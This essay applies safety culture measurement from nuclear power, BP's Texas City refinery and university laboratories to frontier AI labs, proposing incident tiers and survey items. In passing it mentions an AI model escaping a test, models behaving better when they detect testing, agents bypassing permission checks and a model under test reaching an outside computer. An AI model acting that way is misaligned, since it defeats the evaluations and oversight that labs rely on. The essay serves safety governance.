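# Adapting safety culture measurement to frontier AI research organizations

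## What safety culture measurement is and why AI labs want it

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how an organization handles hazards. People measure it through staff surveys, interviews and records of what staff did, so that they can judge the organization before it has an accident. The practice began in nuclear power and spread to chemicals, construction, food production and health care. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the newest candidates for it.

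The idea of safety culture came out of the inquiry into Chernobyl, the nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine where a reactor exploded during a safety test in April 1986. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the plant had delayed the test for many hours so nearby factories could meet end-of-quarter quotas, and that the late shift did not recognize the hazardous condition this created. An expert panel advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the accident that year. Its summary report called for a "nuclear safety culture" at every operating plant (van Nunen, Reniers and Ponnet, 2022, *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach*).

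The panel took five years to define safety culture. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes of organizations and individuals which ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The panel recognized that a definition alone would change little, because everyone in the industry was likely to read it and reply, "But this is what we do already". So it added nine pages of questions that organizations could use to examine themselves. Researchers still don't agree on what safety culture consists of, according to van Nunen and colleagues, and some doubt that anyone can measure it.

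Safety climate, a narrower concept than safety culture, is what staff say about safety priorities in a questionnaire at one moment. Researchers usually study culture through observation and interviews, and climate through questionnaires (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2018). The distinction matters in practice because a company can survey its climate in a week and wrongly claim to have measured its culture.

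### Three kinds of evidence

Questionnaires are the most common tool for measuring safety culture. Every employee answers the same questions, usually anonymously, and managers can compare departments or years. O'Donovan and McAuliffe's *Exploring psychological safety in healthcare teams to inform the development of interventions* (2020) shows what a questionnaire can miss. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be punished. The researchers observed one regular meeting of each of four hospital teams and counted how often people spoke up or stayed silent. They then handed out a survey, and they interviewed 31 staff separately. The survey scores were high, with an average answer about the team leader of 6.7 out of 7 in one team. Yet the observations and interviews revealed silences, and situations in which people had felt much less safe. Four teams from one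 hospital are too few to estimate how common such a gap is. The setting may have widened it, since staff filled in the survey in the same room as their colleagues, straight after the meeting.

Surveys are also subject to nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who skip a survey differ from those who answer. The IAEA's 2016 guide to self-assessment treats a response rate below 70% as a threat to validity. It also says that numbers can lead people to believe the results are more precise than they are.

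A behavioral indicator is a record of what people did. The 1991 panel suggested several for a power plant, including the number of pending work orders and the length of time that safety systems were out of service. A counterpart for an AI lab is the time taken to answer a reported concern. Such records do not depend on candor in the way a survey does, but they can be ambiguous. A fall in reported incidents may mean that fewer things went wrong or that people reported fewer of them. Van Nunen and colleagues cite research from the COVID-19 pandemic in which incident reports fell partly because the work had changed and partly because staff perceived risk differently. People can also game an indicator by improving the measure without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, a manager could achieve an excellent response time by answering every concern within a day with a form letter.

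Qualitative methods include interviews, observation, focus groups and reading internal documents. They can address questions that staff cannot answer with a number from 1 to 7. For example, the panel asks whether operating staff can list recent violations of the plant's operating limits, describe how each one happened and state what has changed since. An interviewer can check the answer against the log. But interviews are not anonymous, and the IAEA guide warns that staff may take the interviewer for an agent of management. People also behave differently when they are observed, and an organization may have written its documents mainly to satisfy outsiders.

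Van Nunen and colleagues conclude that assessors should combine methods, since each has limits that the others can reduce. The three methods won't necessarily converge on a single true value, and their disagreements can be useful. In the hospital, staff rated their team as safe but then described keeping quiet, which gave the assessor a discrepancy to investigate that averaging the two results would have hidden.

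### Measuring before the harm

Safety specialists also sort measures by when they become available. Lagging indicators count harm already done, such as injuries or explosions. Leading indicators measure the conditions that come before harm, such as overdue maintenance or unanswered warnings. Near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not, fall between the two.

Lagging indicators are appealing because nobody disputes that an explosion is bad. But the base rate of accidents (how often they happen per unit of exposure, such as one plant operating for one year) can be so low that a badly run organization and a well run one both have none for decades. Kroll and colleagues note that although harm proves that a system failed, the absence of harm does not prove that it was safe. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on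 studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that had avoided accidents. People in those organizations studied near misses closely and took a run without failures as a sign that they were not looking hard enough.

Leading indicators avoid the wait, but they need validation, which means testing whether a measure tracks the outcome it is meant to indicate. Because disasters are rare, there are few outcomes to test against. An overdue-maintenance figure might predict explosions, or it might only show that the maintenance department is short of staff.

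### What an AI lab does, and who wants to know

Safety culture at an AI lab affects training runs, evaluations, launch decisions and the internal use of unreleased models. In a training run, a model acquires its abilities through a long computation over data, and staff decide what behavior to reward and when to stop and check. In an evaluation, staff run a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. In a launch decision, the lab weighs the test results against a release date and competitors' plans. Internal use can start well before launch, so some of the risk comes before any public release. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) relays an Axios report that staff at both companies fear their new internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely, and accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety.

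The 1991 panel wrote separate questions for research organizations, and one of them applies to evaluations almost unchanged. The panel asked whether there is a mechanism for reporting new information that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis, how people can appeal if the first report is not acted on, and how often they use either process. This question is about escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with the authority to stop or change the work. The panel assumed that research organizations supplied findings to whoever ran the reactor, but an AI lab does the research, designs the system and operates it, so the person who receives the concern may also be responsible for the launch date.

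Demand for measurement comes from several sources. In October 2026 David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken" in The Atlantic. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that OpenAI's reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures. KLVI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted standards like the nuclear industry's. Outsiders have little way to tell whether such a charge or its denial is right, and executives who want to know whether the charge is true of their own company are not much better placed without evidence from their staff.

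Auditors and regulators want that evidence too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of AI labs check whether a company's culture actively seeks out hidden faults, as well as whether it has policies. The EU's code for general-purpose AI contains indicators of risk culture. Some outsiders have begun to score labs from published documents alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 50% for risk culture and 75% for speak-up culture based on its published framework. The risk culture score rested partly on a line about surveying employees, but that survey asks staff to forecast AI capabilities and benchmark results, which has little to do with how the company treats its hazards. The speak-up score rested on promises of anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection, and did not require anyone to observe these in use.

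An AI lab differs from a plant in ways that complicate all three kinds of evidence. One difference is that its hazards are newer. Records of how closely staff follow procedures are informative if someone understands the hazard well enough to write the procedure, but AI labs keep meeting model surprises, which are behaviors that a model's developers did not expect and that may bear on safety (OpenAI's 2026 test escape is one case). Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate this difference. They point out that operating systems and databases have surprised their builders for decades, yet large technology platforms run reliably because engineers rehearse failures and study them afterwards. Their argument is persuasive about causes, since haste and the suppression of bad news do not depend on the technology. But what a good indicator should measure does depend on the technology, so a lab cannot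 simply copy a plant's list of indicators.

Labs also change quickly. The IAEA guide describes culture as slow to change, and recommends questionnaires partly because they set a baseline for later surveys. Robinson wrote that three and a half years at OpenAI made him one of its longest-serving employees. With a workforce that new, comparing survey results from three years apart largely means comparing two different groups of people.

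There are also very few labs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published frontier safety policies in 2025, and the whistleblowing group AIWI invites staff from just six labs to its anonymous survey. Suppose twelve labs each operate for three years without a catastrophe, for a total of 36 lab-years. If each lab had an independent 8% risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of that record would be 0.92^36, or about 5%. Three years without a catastrophe at any lab therefore could not confidently exclude an appalling yearly risk of nearly 8% per lab. Researchers also could not validate a culture survey by correlating its scores with accidents across a dozen companies that have had none.

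Finally, many staff own equity, which ties their savings to the value of the company. The sums are now large. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. The 1991 panel held that a plant should never base its rewards on output alone, and an employee with shares has a reason to prefer an early launch. The employee may also have a reason to give flattering answers if the results might become public. AIWI tells respondents that it does not rank companies, so they gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse.

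### Whether culture can be an instrument

Kroll and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They argue that culture grows out of an organization's history and distribution of power, and that managers cannot install it and expect to reduce risk by a predictable amount. Culture affects which safety actions staff regard as possible and legitimate, but it does not ensure that they take them. In their example, a good culture makes it thinkable for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on the organization having decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Appointing an official critic is likewise not enough on its own. In experiments on team dynamics, a participant assigned to play devil's advocate had little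 effect when the others knew that the dissent was a formality. A practice that people mistake for a solution also becomes a hazard, because they stop looking for a real one.

The comparison with an operating system comes from the sociologist Susan Silbey. One criticism in her paper *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) is that people who try to measure safety culture often measure the attitudes and behavior of the lowest-ranking staff, who have the least authority, and overlook conflicts of interest and differences of power. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014) object that separating "safety" culture from the rest of an organization's culture risks losing the rigor that made the concept useful. Silbey's criticism is especially relevant to an AI lab, where engineers may report every anomaly they see and score well on any survey, but the launch may still go ahead because four executives want it to.

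The 1991 panel of nuclear experts gave an early answer to this objection. It conceded that attitudes are intangible, but held that they produce tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test the underlying attitudes. The IAEA guide makes a more limited claim. It tells managers to treat an assessment as a way of understanding how culture influences safety, not as a definitive statement of what the culture is. On this view, a lab can learn, for example, that concerns about evaluations wait six weeks for an answer, and can act on that without claiming to have measured its culture as a whole.

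Kroll and colleagues call the validation of governance practices a critical open problem, which suggests they don't consider measurement hopeless. They also praise the error budget, which software companies use to keep services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and they delay new features when a service exceeds the limit. Executives can often override the rule, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires them to hold a review afterwards. The measurement changes decisions because people with authority committed to act on it before they knew the result. The precedent is weaker than it looks, since downtime is easy to count and drives customers away. Where safety runs against a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that the commitment will have to come from outside, for example through regulation.

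So the objection rules out using a culture score as proof of safety, but not using a measure to inform a particular decision. But the panel's reply has a gap, because the signs that good attitudes produce can also appear without them. The panel itself warned that people can apply good practices mechanically. A short queue of unanswered concerns is evidence of a healthy lab only to the extent that healthy labs have short queues more often than unhealthy ones do. That needs to be tested, and the answer can change once staff know that somebody is watching the queue.

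## The Texas City refinery explosion and the difference between personal and process safety

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, exploded in March 2005 while its managers were reporting excellent safety figures. The figures described personal safety, the protection of individuals from frequent, limited injuries, such as those from falls. The explosion was a failure of process safety, the prevention of rare, severe failures of a hazardous system. BP had taken its personal safety figures as evidence of process safety.

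*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs the accident. On the morning of March 23, 2005, operators restarted a unit that makes a gasoline component after a maintenance outage. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while it rose, and at 1:04 p.m. the control system showed 7.9 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. At 1:20 p.m. the vapor exploded, probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. All the dead were contractors working in or around trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment that overflowed.

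BP judged the refinery's safety largely by its recordable injury rate, the yearly number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. In July 2004 the refinery's managers showed a visiting BP executive a "best ever" rate. Four months earlier a ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire, and two months earlier a contractor had died in a fall. BP counted a death in its version of the rate the same as any other recordable injury, such as a sprain.

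Other figures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, loss-of-containment incidents, in which hazardous material escapes from its equipment, rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process safety action items that staff had closed fell from 95% to 79%. There had also been warning signs at the tower, where the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of startups over the previous five years. The stack had released flammable material eight times before, and BP had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents.

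Personal safety and process safety depend on different work. Seat belts and handrails prevent everyday injuries, while pipe inspections and working alarms prevent explosions, so a company can cut its inspection budget without causing more everyday injuries. BP could have learned this from three incidents in 2000 at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, after which British regulators concluded that the company needed separate indicators for major hazards. The US workplace safety regulator could also miss these hazards because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

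### The Telos study

One measure did detect the danger. In late 2004 the refinery's manager commissioned a culture study from a consultancy, the Telos Group, to learn the "brutal facts". According to the CSB, the consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors. They reported their findings in January 2005, about two months before the explosion.

Workers blamed accidents on production pressure, lack of time and understaffing. They said dangerous equipment stayed in service after they had pointed it out, because the unit could not "come down now". They thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe. In the same survey, they ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. According to the consultants,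 managers focused on seat belts because an injury counted against whoever was in charge at the time, whereas a neglected pipe would probably fail under a later manager.

The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. In February they presented them to two senior BP executives and asked for $41 million of that year's budget cuts to be restored in the following year's budget. On March 17, six days before the explosion, the manager summarized the study for all supervisors and told them in the same message that safety performance so far in 2005 "may be the best ever". The CSB also learned that BP's executives had considered intervening further but had not done so because the injury rate had improved.

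The CSB selected these warnings with hindsight, and equally negative surveys may exist at plants that never exploded. Still, the study deserves more weight than a general complaint about morale. The consultants, who had other clients for comparison, said they had never met such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. The workers also named specific weaknesses, including training, staffing and deferred repairs, that investigators later found among the causes. But nobody at BP had decided in advance what survey result would delay a startup, the kind of commitment a software company makes when it sets an error budget.

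### The Baker Panel's survey

After the explosion, BP followed the CSB's recommendation and set up an independent panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries. It found no questionnaire suited to process safety, so it wrote one with 65 statements. Respondents could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree, or choose a question mark if they did not know or had no opinion. In May 2006, 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) responded.

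Answers differed widely between refineries. Among employees who worked close to process hazards, 95% at Cherry Point in Washington state said that the culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns, compared with 72% at Texas City and 67% at Toledo, Ohio. Differences between jobs could be just as large. The table shows the percentage who disagreed that their refinery's managers showed a real commitment to process safety through actions rather than "empty slogans".

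| Job | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 17 | 12 | 29 | 54 | 16 |
| Maintenance technicians | 19 | 5 | 31 | 44 | 18 |
| Contractors | 17 | 17 | 19 | 26 | 18 |
| Operations managers | 0 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 4 |

At Toledo, operators were more than four times as likely as operations managers to doubt management's commitment. A survey of managers alone would have made the refinery look healthy. The item also partly addresses Susan Silbey's criticism that culture surveys scrutinize the people with the least authority, because here those people were judging their superiors.

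The Baker Panel set a stricter standard than ordinary workplace surveys do. It thought negative answers approaching 20% deserved management's attention, because operators' doubts about the commitment to preventing explosions are more serious than dislike of a boss. But the panel had no results from other companies, or from before the explosion, for comparison. By the time of the survey, BP had shut Texas City down for six months, inspected its equipment and begun a cautious restart, so the answers cannot show how the refinery would have scored in early 2005.

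Some answers are also hard to interpret. Only 5% of Cherry Point's maintenance technicians dismissed management's commitment as slogans, yet 41% agreed that in their own work group process safety was "secondary to achieving production goals". Among contractors there, the figures were 17% and 41%, while operators answered the two statements at nearly the same rate. Technicians and contractors may have had worse experiences in their own groups. Or some may have misread the second statement, because agreeing with it signaled a problem, whereas agreeing with most of the other statements was a good sign.

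An inspection at Whiting, Indiana, exposed a more serious limit of safety culture surveys. The refinery used rupture disks, which burst to relieve excess pressure when the difference between their two sides passes a set level. Pressure trapped behind a disk can therefore delay the burst. The Baker Panel's engineers found that staff had recorded excess pressure behind seven of the eight disks on one tower in every quarterly log for two years. Yet 87% of Whiting's employees in hazard-related jobs said that the culture encouraged raising process safety concerns. Staff may feel free to report hazards and still not recognize one that they record every three months. This problem is likely to be more common at AI labs, because fewer people there know what a warning looks like.

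### Four tiers of indicators

In 2007 the Baker Panel noted that the refining industry had no agreed set of process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, released one in April 2010, according to *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, sorts indicators into four tiers.

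Tier 1 counts the process safety events with the worst consequences, such as the Texas City explosion. Tier 2 counts less severe events, such as a leak that causes a burn needing medical treatment but no time off work. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a startup in which liquid rises past the tower's safe limit and operators bring it back down. Tier 4 tracks operating discipline and the management system, using measures such as the share of inspections that are overdue. The tiers run from lagging indicators to leading ones, and events generally become more common further down, so a refinery that may go decades without a Tier 1 event can still find overdue inspections every month.

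API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at each facility. One reason for the division is that two refineries may define an overdue inspection differently. The drawback is that public reports mostly cover harm that has already happened.

The practice excludes slips, trips and falls unless they occur while people are responding to a release. It also excludes research laboratories, though it covers pilot plants, according to the standards site GlobalSpec. An AI lab could copy the first exclusion but not the second, because its researchers are often the first people to run a dangerous model.

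### What an AI lab should count

API says in its guide to reporting these events that the scheme may suit other industries where loss of containment can cause harm. A version for AI labs could start with harms that, like falls, are frequent, visible and usually limited, such as a chatbot insulting someone or telling a crude joke that a user complains about. These are easy to count because users report many of them.

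The next step is to list the severe harms the lab most wants to prevent. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Thieves might copy its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned, and run it without the lab's protections. An AI agent might break into computers it was not supposed to reach.

The next step is to identify the barriers meant to prevent a major accident. Safeguards are the trained refusals and filters that block dangerous requests. Containment limits what a model can reach while it is working or under test. Weight security protects the model's weights from theft. Staff use evaluations, which block nothing themselves, to judge how strong the other barriers need to be. An evaluation that underestimates a model's capabilities is like the level gauge on the Texas City tower, which read 7.9 feet when the true level was far higher.

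Finally, count failures of these barriers, and sort them by how far each one got.

| Tier | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| 1 | Thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model |
| 2 | A model under test reaches an outside computer, and staff stop it after minor damage |
| 3 | A tester gets past a model's refusals on a weapons question, but a separate filter blocks the answer |
| 4 | A third of known safeguard bypasses are still open after 30 days |

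A culture measure for an AI lab should focus on the bottom two rows and how people respond to them. It should show whether staff notice and report a weakened barrier, and whether anyone repairs it when the repair would delay a launch.

The analogy is imperfect, because frequent and visible AI harms can also be serious. A chatbot encouraging suicidal users to hurt themselves should not be grouped with one telling crude jokes. A flaw in a popular model can also reach millions of users in a day, far more people than a loose handrail on one staircase endangers. Personal safety was a serious matter at BP too, where driving accounted for 70% of employee and contractor deaths in 2003. The Baker Panel criticized BP for neglecting process safety and did not object to its work on personal safety.

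Small and large harms may also share a cause more often with AI models than in a refinery. A wet floor that makes a worker slip has little to do with the pressure in a tower, but a trick that makes a model swear may also make it explain how to culture a pathogen. A lab should therefore record which barrier failed in each incident as well as how much harm followed, because some complaints that seem minor will turn out to be near misses for something much worse.

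Inspection is also less reliable, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, while the thickness of a pipe wall is the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. A lab could complete every evaluation on schedule and still understand the hazard poorly. Survey answers may differ too. The workers whose answers alarmed the Telos consultants spent their days beside the equipment. Most AI lab staff are no closer to the potential harm than anyone else, so their answers may express less fear for the same level of danger.

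### A lab whose figures disagree

Suppose an AI lab moves engineers from maintaining safeguards to polishing its chatbot's answers. As a result, annual complaints about offensive outputs fall from 4,000 to 2,200, while failures of the barriers against catastrophe rise from 20 to 45. If the lab adds everything into one incident count, the total falls from 4,020 to 2,245. This looks like a 44% improvement, although barrier failures have more than doubled.

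A lab's yearly risk of a severe accident can rise even as its AI agents become more reliable, if the agents do much more work. Suppose they carried out one million tasks in the first year, with 20 failures, and three million in the second, with 45. Failures per million tasks fell from 20 to 15, which is a real improvement in reliability. But if each failure has the same small chance of leading to a severe accident, the yearly risk depends on the number of failures, and that is 2.25 times what it was. The lab therefore needs to track the failure rate to see whether its engineering is improving, along with the number of failures to see whether the improvement is keeping up with growth.

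They might also say that staff have become better at reporting failures. The lab can check this with tests that do not depend on staff reports. For example, it could try 500 comparable attacks on its safeguards each month. If the safeguards stopped 490 at the start of the year and 460 at the end, better reporting cannot explain the drop. The lab could also track how long it takes to repair a known bypass. An increase from six days to 25 would be comparable to BP's unfinished action items.

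### Three questions for AI lab staff

The Baker Panel's most useful survey items for an AI lab concern hazard controls. One covers whether alarms and other safety devices are regularly tested and maintained. "Regularly" is vague, so a lab could ask staff to respond to a more specific statement: "In the past three months, someone outside the team that built them has tested the safeguards on the model I work with." Maintenance needs its own item, since a team can test a filter every week and never fix it.

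Another item reads, "Disabled or failed process safety devices are restored to service as soon as possible." Under deadline pressure, staff can take "as soon as possible" to mean after the launch. A version for AI labs could read, "When a safeguard or monitor fails, we pause the work it protects until someone has restored it." The lab can compare the answers with its logs.

The third item asks whether operators have the power to act, including by shutting down, when a safety device fails. A lab's version might read, "If monitoring fails during a training run or an agent's task, I can stop the work without asking a manager first." Staff may never have tried this, so the lab should also run drills.

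All three should keep a "don't know" option, and the lab should report those answers separately, because it is useful to learn that an engineer doesn't know whether anyone has tested a safeguard. When the Baker Panel asked about the power to shut down, 29% of Whiting's maintenance technicians did not know or had no opinion, while only 13% said no.

The Baker Panel's anonymity rule will cause more trouble. The panel published no results for groups of fewer than 15 people, but the team that maintains a lab's safeguards may have only ten. Suppose six of them say that failed safeguards stay broken, and the lab reports their answers as part of a department of 200, where ten others say the same. The published figure would be 8%, well below the level that would have worried the panel, even though 60% of the people who do the repairs reported the problem. For a team that small, the lab would need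 to rely on confidential interviews and repair records.

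## University laboratories and the missing count of accidents

Unlike BP, which could calculate an injury rate but misread it, most universities can't calculate one for their laboratories. Researchers began measuring safety culture in these laboratories in earnest after a death in 2008 and a serious explosion in 2010, but they have had no reliable accident rate to check their results against. AI labs could have the same problem, since they also do open-ended research with staff who move on quickly.

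On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), spilled a chemical that catches fire in air. It set her clothes alight, and she died about three weeks later. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) recounts that her supervisor had not trained her to handle the chemical and that she was not wearing a lab coat. According to LAist, university inspectors had found people working without lab coats in the same laboratory two months earlier, and nobody had corrected the problem by the time of the fire.

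In January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated. The CSB's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* says the supervisors had set a limit of 100 milligrams but passed it on only by word of mouth. None of the students investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. The injured student and a colleague made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit, to avoid preparing several small batches. No rule required them to ask first. About three years earlier, another student in the same research groups had made 30 grams of an explosive by confusing units. The supervisor immediately divided it into safer quantities while the student who was later injured watched, but nobody reported the near miss outside the groups.

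### What scientists said in 2012

The University of California founded a Center for Laboratory Safety in response to Sangji's death. In 2012 the center worked with Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, a safety software company, to survey scientists about their injuries, training and attitudes. About 2,400 people, mostly from the United States and Britain, answered the questionnaire of almost 100 questions, according to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, a reprint of *Nature*'s report from January 2013. About 86% believed their laboratories were safe, but just under half had suffered an injury.

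Those two figures conflict less than they seem to. The injury figure covers no set period, so a professor who pricked a finger decades ago counts the same as a student who inhaled a chemical last week. Most of the injuries were also minor. The more worrying findings are that over a quarter of junior researchers had hidden an injury from their supervisor or simply not reported it, and that only 60% of respondents had been trained on the specific hazards they worked with. Views on safety also differed by rank, as they did at BP's refineries. Evans, in *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?*, reports that 94% of senior researchers thought appropriate safety measures were in place, compared with 69% of junior ones.

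The sample was weak. The organizers emailed research leaders and people who had registered on *Nature*'s website, and encouraged the leaders to forward the survey. The center's director said in a UCLA interview that the survey went to more than 20,000 people, which implies a response rate of at most 12%, far below the IAEA's 70% mark. Because of the forwarding, nobody knows how many people received it.

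*From Survey to Action*, a newer study published in June 2026, found the same confidence among 245 laboratory workers at one large university. Of those who described their laboratory's risk, 52% called it moderate or high, yet 96% of respondents called their laboratory safe. The study suggests that people had come to regard risk as normal. They may also have meant that the work was dangerous but well controlled, which is reasonable to believe of a good laboratory. But only 68% said that their laboratory documented near misses, and workers in a laboratory without those records have little basis for judging how well its controls work.

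### Universities, government and industry

In a 2016 paper, Imke Schröder and colleagues compared American responses to the 2012 survey from universities, government and industry. They had 991 respondents from universities, 133 from government and 120 from industry, according to UCLA's press release, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015). The table shows the percentages that Ménard and Trant take from the paper.

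| Reported practice | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses risk | 18 | 36 | 43 |
| Consistently wears a lab coat | 66 | 73 | 87 |
| Consistently wears eye protection | 61 | 76 | 83 |

The first row probably refers to formal assessment, because more than half of the American scientists in the survey said they assessed risk informally. The industry figures come from only 120 people, so they have a sampling error of up to nine percentage points. Industry researchers may also have felt more pressure to say that they followed the rules. Still, the difference is in the same direction in all three rows.

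Schröder's group also found that 72% of junior academics whose supervisors did not actively support safety had witnessed or suffered three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose supervisors checked that people worked safely. These numbers are hard to reconcile with *Nature*'s report that only 30% of all respondents had witnessed even one major injury, so the press release may have misdescribed the categories. The direction of the difference is more credible than its size. But the same people rated their supervisors and recalled the injuries, and someone who has seen a bad accident may judge the supervisor more harshly as a result. Schröder said that the relationship was not necessarily causal.

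Ménard and Trant found no study that had tested laboratory workers' attitudes against an objective record, such as accident frequency or violations found at inspections.

### Why nobody knows the accident rate

Calculating a base rate requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, and universities lack both. To Ménard and Trant's knowledge, no researcher, university or regulator has compiled the yearly number of accidents in academic laboratories. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had listed 120 since 2001. *History of Laboratory Safety at UCLA* (Merlic, 2019) reports that UCLA alone recorded 1,080 laboratory incidents that caused injury or illness between 2008 and 2017. The CSB's list is shorter because it includes only accidents severe enough that universities had to report them.

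OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, does not require universities to keep routine injury records unless the government asks for them (*Non-Mandatory Appendix A to Subpart B*). Universities must still report deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and the loss of an eye. The rules cover only people who count as employees, and many students don't. Laboratory workers also often deal with injuries themselves. In the studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed, 25% to 38% of them had been in an accident or had an injury that they did not report to their supervisor.

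The time researchers spend exposed to hazards is just as poorly known. *Analyzing academic laboratory accidents to prevent accidents* (Merlic, 2018) gives a rate calculated by UCLA of 0.7 recordable cases a year per 100 researchers. But researchers differ greatly in how long they spend near hazards. In the University of Maryland's *Research Safety Survey* (2021), half of the supervisors spent less than two hours a day in the laboratory, while 58% of other researchers spent six or more. If two departments each have 100 people and three injuries a year, their injury rates per person are the same. But if people spend 30 hours a week at the bench in the first department and ten in the second, the injury rate per hour is three times as high in the second.

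Counting hours worked would not give a useful accident rate either, because an hour with a laser has little in common with an hour with explosives. The CSB contrasts university research with refineries, which make a limited number of products within well-defined operating limits. Two students in one laboratory may face different hazards, and each may change an experiment from one week to the next. The experiment ends and the student graduates before anyone can gather enough hours to estimate a rate. Students also have good reason to hurry, and the National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) quotes one as saying that "time is thesis".

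People have confidently compared laboratory accident rates anyway. According to Lab Manager, executives from Dow, Corning and DuPont wrote that OSHA statistics showed researchers were 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. Yet Ménard and Trant say that OSHA has never compiled the academic accident reports it receives. Merlic's 2018 slides give yearly accident rates in California of 2.9% for colleges and universities and 2.8% for chemical manufacturing. That comparison is no better for judging laboratories, because university employees include librarians and cooks.

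A better safety culture can even increase the number of recorded accidents. In 2009, UCLA's chemistry department began a strict safety program that required staff to report every laboratory accident. Recorded incidents rose in 2010 and 2011, then fell from 2012 onward. The counts from those first two years alone would have made the program look like a failure. Merlic's 2019 slides also show that trainees were more willing to report incidents to supervisors who held frequent safety discussions.

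Inspections avoid part of this problem, because a university knows how many it has carried out. The sociologist Susan Silbey led a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that followed inspection records over seven years. But inspections only help if someone acts on the findings. Inspectors had already noted the lack of lab coats in Sangji's laboratory.

### What is different at an AI lab

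Several of these difficulties also apply to AI labs. Staff turnover is high, and a team may give its model new tools or a new training method every month. People deal with small failures informally. An engineer who sees an AI agent delete the wrong file may restore it, add a line to the agent's instructions and carry on. A legal duty to report only the most serious incidents would not cover such failures, just as OSHA's rule does not cover most laboratory injuries.

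But AI labs keep far better records of their work than university laboratories do. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding-agent sessions over five months, and about 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts. A chemistry department has no comparable record, because no device tracks how long each student spends near an open flask.

Logs also let an AI lab count failures that nobody noticed at the time. If staff discover in June that agents have been bypassing a permission check, they can search every session since January for the same behavior. UCLA has no comparable way to count the spills that students cleaned up and forgot in 2009.

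Someone must still decide which log entries are failures. A stricter monitor will find more of them, much as mandatory reporting probably did in UCLA's chemistry department, so a lab should run the new monitor on old logs before it concludes that failures are becoming more common. Labs may also fail to learn from the data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incident reports does not reduce risk by itself, and says the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

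### Choosing a unit of exposure

The other half of the rate, exposure, is harder for AI labs to measure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how much people use the systems and how often each use causes harm. To separate these, analysts need a unit of exposure. Miles driven is an obvious unit for self-driving cars, but most AI systems have no equivalent, and the substitutes can be strained. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates exposure to deepfakes partly from the number of programmers who have bookmarked deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub.

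A reasonable measure of exposure doesn't help much if the incident count is poor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that AI use is growing substantially faster than AI incidents, which suggests a falling incident rate. But its incident index combines actual harms, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits, so it is hard to say which of these is becoming rarer.

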